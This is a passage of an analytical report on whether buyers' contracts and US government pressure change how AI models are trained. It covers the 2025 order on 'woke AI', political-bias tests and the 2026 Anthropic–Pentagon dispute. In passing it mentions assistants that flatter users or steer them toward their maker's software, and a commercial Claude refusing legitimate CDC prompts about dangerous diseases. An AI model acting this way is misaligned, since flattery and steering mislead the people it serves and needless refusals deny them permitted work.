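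A lack of public reporting is a weaker explanation for the absence of known terminations. Federal agencies must report terminations for default in the public database, and a large vendor would have strong reasons to appeal one. The database entry might not mention AI, but trade reporters who follow every draft of the GSA clause would probably notice if an agency ended a major AI contract.

Most likely, therefore, the newest terms are untested and buyers have mostly not used the older ones. Some minor faults may have been corrected privately. Deterrence probably works best against data misuse and worst against flattery and favouritism, which employees are least able to detect themselves.

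Buyers can make their clauses easier to enforce without going to court. An agency that finds a fault should send a written notice, even if it intends to keep the assistant, because continued payment can count against it later. Private contracts can include a no-waiver term, under which a buyer that overlooks one breach keeps its rights over the next. Agencies could report each notice, correction and withheld payment to GSA's repository, and members of the GovAI Coalition could pool the same records without naming vendors. After a year or two, those records would show whether buyers were settling disputes quietly or not raising them.

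## Whether buyer pressure reaches how models are trained

A vendor may change its product to win or keep a customer even if nobody enforces a clause. How much this helps employees depends on whether the vendor changes the model's training or only a setting or a document. In 2025 and 2026 the US government twice used its purchases to pressure AI developers, first asking for politically neutral models and later asking Anthropic to drop limits on how the military could use Claude.

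### The order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells agencies to buy only language models "developed in accordance with" two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, which suggests that developers would have to change how they build models. But the order also told the budget office to let vendors meet the requirement for transparency about ideological judgments by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results, and to give them latitude in how they complied. The office's director, Russell Vought, then built its guidance, M-26-04, largely around tiers of disclosure. A developer could therefore meet much of the requirement by documenting work it had already done.

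OpenAI had started such work before the order. Its *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025), published eight days earlier, described ChatGPT as objective by default. By then, the company had spent several months holding feedback sessions with users and civil society groups across the political spectrum, and was developing new tests for political bias.

OpenAI published the results that October in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). The test used about 500 questions on 100 topics, written from five political perspectives. A grading model checked the answers for five faults, such as stating political opinions as the assistant's own or covering only one side of a dispute. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models. GPT-4o's worst score was 0.107 on OpenAI's scale from 0 to 1, so a 30% drop would be about 0.03. OpenAI had released GPT-5 only 15 days after Trump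 signed the order, too soon for the order to have had much influence on its training.

Anthropic's training on political topics goes back further. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) reports that the company had rewarded its models since early 2024 for traits such as discussing politics objectively and avoiding strong partisan stances. Anthropic had also reported a political bias assessment for each new model since February 2025. The newest change the paper described added instructions on even-handedness to the system prompt of Anthropic's own Claude apps.

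Anthropic also compared six models on 1,350 pairs of requests. The two requests in each pair were for similar help but took opposing political sides, and a model scored well if it helped both sides equally well.

| Model | Even-handedness score | System prompt used in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 | 96% | xAI's |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Anthropic's |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Anthropic's |
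| GPT-5 | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Meta's |

We can't tell from these scores whether training or instructions produced them, because some models had a system prompt and others did not. The scores also depend on how bias is defined. *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay on how people perceive these models, reports that Grok was rated the most left-wing of the major models on contentious questions. A buyer that asks for a "neutral" assistant should therefore name the test it will use.

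There is less evidence about Google. One of Trump's examples was an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. This resembles an episode in which, as Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes, Gemini's historically inaccurate pictures caused a public backlash. Google paused Gemini's generation of pictures of people in February 2024, 17 months before his order. Google agreed in August 2025 to supply Gemini to federal agencies, but does not appear to have attributed any change in Gemini's training to the order.

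At xAI, the strongest influence seems to have been the owner, Elon Musk. According to a New York Times analysis of Grok's answers to 41 political questions, summarized by The Decoder, changes to the system prompt moved the public version of Grok to the right, especially on government and the economy. These changes often followed direct feedback from Musk. A business version without that prompt gave more neutral answers. xAI could thus give two audiences politically different answers without training two models.

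### Did the order cause the changes?

The dates suggest that most of the work was already under way. Political influence is still possible, because companies could see before July 2025 that the new administration disliked what it called "woke" AI, and some may have acted early. But companies also had commercial reasons for the work. Harrison (2025) described a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in popular models. The researchers also found that a simple prompt could get many models to take a more neutral stance, which more users trusted.

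The order probably had more influence on what companies published, and when. Two of the largest developers released detailed bias tests within four months of it, while the budget office was still writing its guidance. Neither OpenAI's October post nor Anthropic's November post mentions the order, although a company might not want to admit that a government had influenced its model's politics. Better evidence would be a training change that a developer made after July 2025 and attributed to the federal requirement, but none of the four companies seems to have announced one.

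### A buyer that wanted fewer limits

The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, was about removing the vendor's restrictions. The fullest account of its origins is *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The department was already using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic's usage policy allowed the department to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to remove all such limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

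| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders "any lawful use" terms into all of the department's AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 27 February to accept |
| 26 February | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refuses |
| 27 February | Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology; Hegseth forbids military contractors to do any business with the company |
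| 4 March | Anthropic receives formal notice that it is a "supply chain risk" |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and Washington |
| 26 March | The California judge suspends the measures challenged there |
| 8 April | The Washington appeals court refuses to suspend a separate designation |
| 27 August | The California judge rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | The Washington appeals court upholds the department's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one |
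| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case |

Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also wrote that AI made new forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic said that giving up the two limits would contradict the company's founding purpose.

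The department's main argument was that the government, not a supplier, should decide which lawful military operations to carry out. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. According to Under Secretary Emil Michael, Anthropic had suggested in December that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. A military has good reason to reject that arrangement, even if it agrees with the two limits.

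Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The evidence for this was weak. Anthropic showed that it could not access or change a model once the department had deployed it, and the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

Agencies acted on Trump's order within days. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform for agencies, and the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs also moved to cut off Claude. After the March ruling, the administration took steps to let government staff and contractors keep using Claude, according to China Daily's *Court rebuffs Anthropic in AI battle with Pentagon* (2026).

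### Where the litigation stands

Two courts are involved because the department relied on two laws. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that no American company had received such a designation before.

Judge Rita Lin in California ruled on the government-wide ban, the ban on contractors and a designation under a 2010 law. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing it and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also wrote that the department was free to choose another AI vendor. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government was expected to appeal.

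The Washington case concerns a separate designation under a 2018 law on federal supply-chain security. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that balancing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility and that he had not exceeded his authority. Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree to hear the case because it had reversed several earlier rulings that favoured the executive.

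For now, the department may keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors supply, but the California ruling blocks the broader bans. Contractors remain cautious. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

### What rival vendors accepted

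OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in a memo to staff as "safety theater". Amodei ran Anthropic, a competitor that had just lost the Pentagon as a customer, so his description is not reliable evidence of what OpenAI agreed to.

Hegseth's January instruction is a better guide, because it applied to all the department's contracts for AI services. Any vendor that has signed such a contract since then should have accepted "any lawful use", unless the department made an exception. But a vendor might accept that wording and still supply a model trained in a way that makes it refuse some lawful requests. One would need to both read a rival's contract and test its model to know what it had conceded.

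The dispute was about contract terms, not training. Anthropic limited the department's use of the model only by contract and had no technical means of enforcing those limits. If Amodei had signed, officials would have gained permission to do more with the same model.

The case also shows that a buyer's leverage can work against the people a vendor's limits protect. GSA's abandoned licence for any lawful government purpose posed the same risk. A private employer that wanted to remove a protection for staff could likewise argue, with some justification, that a supplier should not dictate how it manages its workforce.

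Anthropic did not give in, so the department turned to other suppliers, as any buyer can. The bans and designations relied on powers that no private employer has. Anthropic's lawyer made a similar distinction in court, arguing that a government dissatisfied with the model could choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

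### What the Pentagon contract was worth to Anthropic

The agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, which is $100 million a year or $25 million a quarter. *Fortune* reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that the company's revenue for that quarter was $17 billion. The contract's share was therefore at most

$25 million ÷ $17,000 million ≈ 0.15%

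That share was much larger when the parties signed. Revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. *Fortune*'s quarterly growth rates (about 144%, then 47%) imply revenue of roughly $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when the dispute came to a head.

| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Contract's maximum share |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | 1.8% |
| First quarter of 2026 | About $4.7 billion | 0.5% |
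| Third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | 0.15% |

The contract alone gave the department little financial power over Anthropic, even in early 2026. The wider ban was a far greater threat. Anthropic feared the ban would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", because contractors and other customers might leave too. A loss of $3 billion would be 30 times the contract's yearly maximum. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

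An ordinary employer has much less influence. One that pays $360,000 a year for an assistant would provide about 0.0005% of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

### Why one customer seldom changes a shared model

Suppose a buyer that provides 0.15% of a developer's revenue threatens to leave unless the developer retrains its model. If the change would drive away other customers worth more than 0.15% of revenue, the developer would lose money by agreeing, even before paying for the training. Most employers might well like assistants that flatter users less, but a developer that isn't sure of this has little reason to risk losing other customers for one contract.

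A developer can avoid the risk by training a separate version, but it must pay to do so again with every new release. Anthropic told the California court that it cannot update a Claude model like ordinary software and must train a new one to replace it. Cloud providers and the Defense Department then test each new model before approving it for operational use. A vendor will usually offer a single customer something cheaper than a separately trained version.

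| What the vendor changes | Example | Who else is affected |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Anthropic's usage policy for the Defense Department | Nobody |
| Hosting | Gemini for Government, which runs in a specially secured part of Google's cloud | Nobody |
| System prompt | The public and business versions of Grok | Only users of that version |
| A separate model | Claude Gov | Other customers in the same market |
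| Training of the shared model | Anthropic's training on political even-handedness | Every customer |

A product with "government" in its name does not necessarily use a differently trained model. Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government* covers federal security standards, including which services an agency may use and how to set them up. Claude Gov comes closer to a separate model. Claude Gov's monitoring records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitoring cannot interrupt the model or change its answers.

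In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. The model refused some of the agency's prompts, although CDC staff have legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous diseases. Anthropic worked with its partners to adapt the model's use to the CDC's mission. Claude then behaved differently for CDC staff, but the court record does not suggest that it changed for anyone else.

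A customer-specific change is enough to fix many workplace problems. A vendor could, for example, give one employer's assistant an instruction against sycophancy like those Pulipaka and colleagues tested. Anthropic likewise lets companies that build on Claude through its API set their own approach to political topics. But the vendor can change or remove such fixes at any time, and they don't help employees elsewhere.

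### When many buyers ask for the same thing

Defenders of procurement can reply that buyers can act together. At the third-quarter rate, 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue would be $680 million, or about 1,900 employers paying $360,000 each. The GovAI Coalition's 900 or so member agencies would together account for just under 0.5% of that revenue if each paid Anthropic $360,000. In practice they use several vendors, and many surely spend far less.

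Besides its size, the group has the advantage that its members want the same change. If hundreds of customers ask for it, the developer has some evidence that others will welcome it too, which reduces the risk of losing them. The developer can also spread the cost of training over the whole group. This is probably why Claude Gov exists, since many defence and intelligence users needed a model with fewer refusals and could share one. In August 2025 Anthropic and GSA announced that they would offer Claude Gov to all three branches of the federal government.

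Demand from large numbers of people has changed shared models before. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update after users complained publicly. Google paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people after a similar outcry. Demand may also have made models more politically even-handed, though more slowly. According to *AI's Political Architecture*, Democrats, Republicans and independents all seemed to prefer less slanted answers, so developers could move in that direction without offending a large group of customers.

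In these three cases the pressure came mainly from the public rather than from organizations acting through their contracts. The best example of a buyer's terms spreading to other customers is the Dutch negotiation over Microsoft Office, which changed contract terms and privacy settings. Organized buyers could therefore plausibly change how a model is trained, but nobody seems to have documented a case of this.

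The public also reacted to faults that anyone could see in a screenshot. An assistant that recommends its maker's software slightly too often would not cause an outcry, because no single answer looks wrong. Buyers would have to find that fault by pooling their test results, then all ask for the same correction. Anthropic has published the questions and grading instructions for its political test so that other developers can run it. If a group of buyers published similar tests for flattery and commercial steering, developers would have one target to train towards instead of hundreds of differently worded contract clauses.

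Employers might also agree on demands that their staff would oppose. Many employers would probably like detailed reports on how employees use an assistant, and a vendor that received the same request from a thousand of them could make such reports the default. Employees would therefore need their own representatives in the group that writes the common terms.
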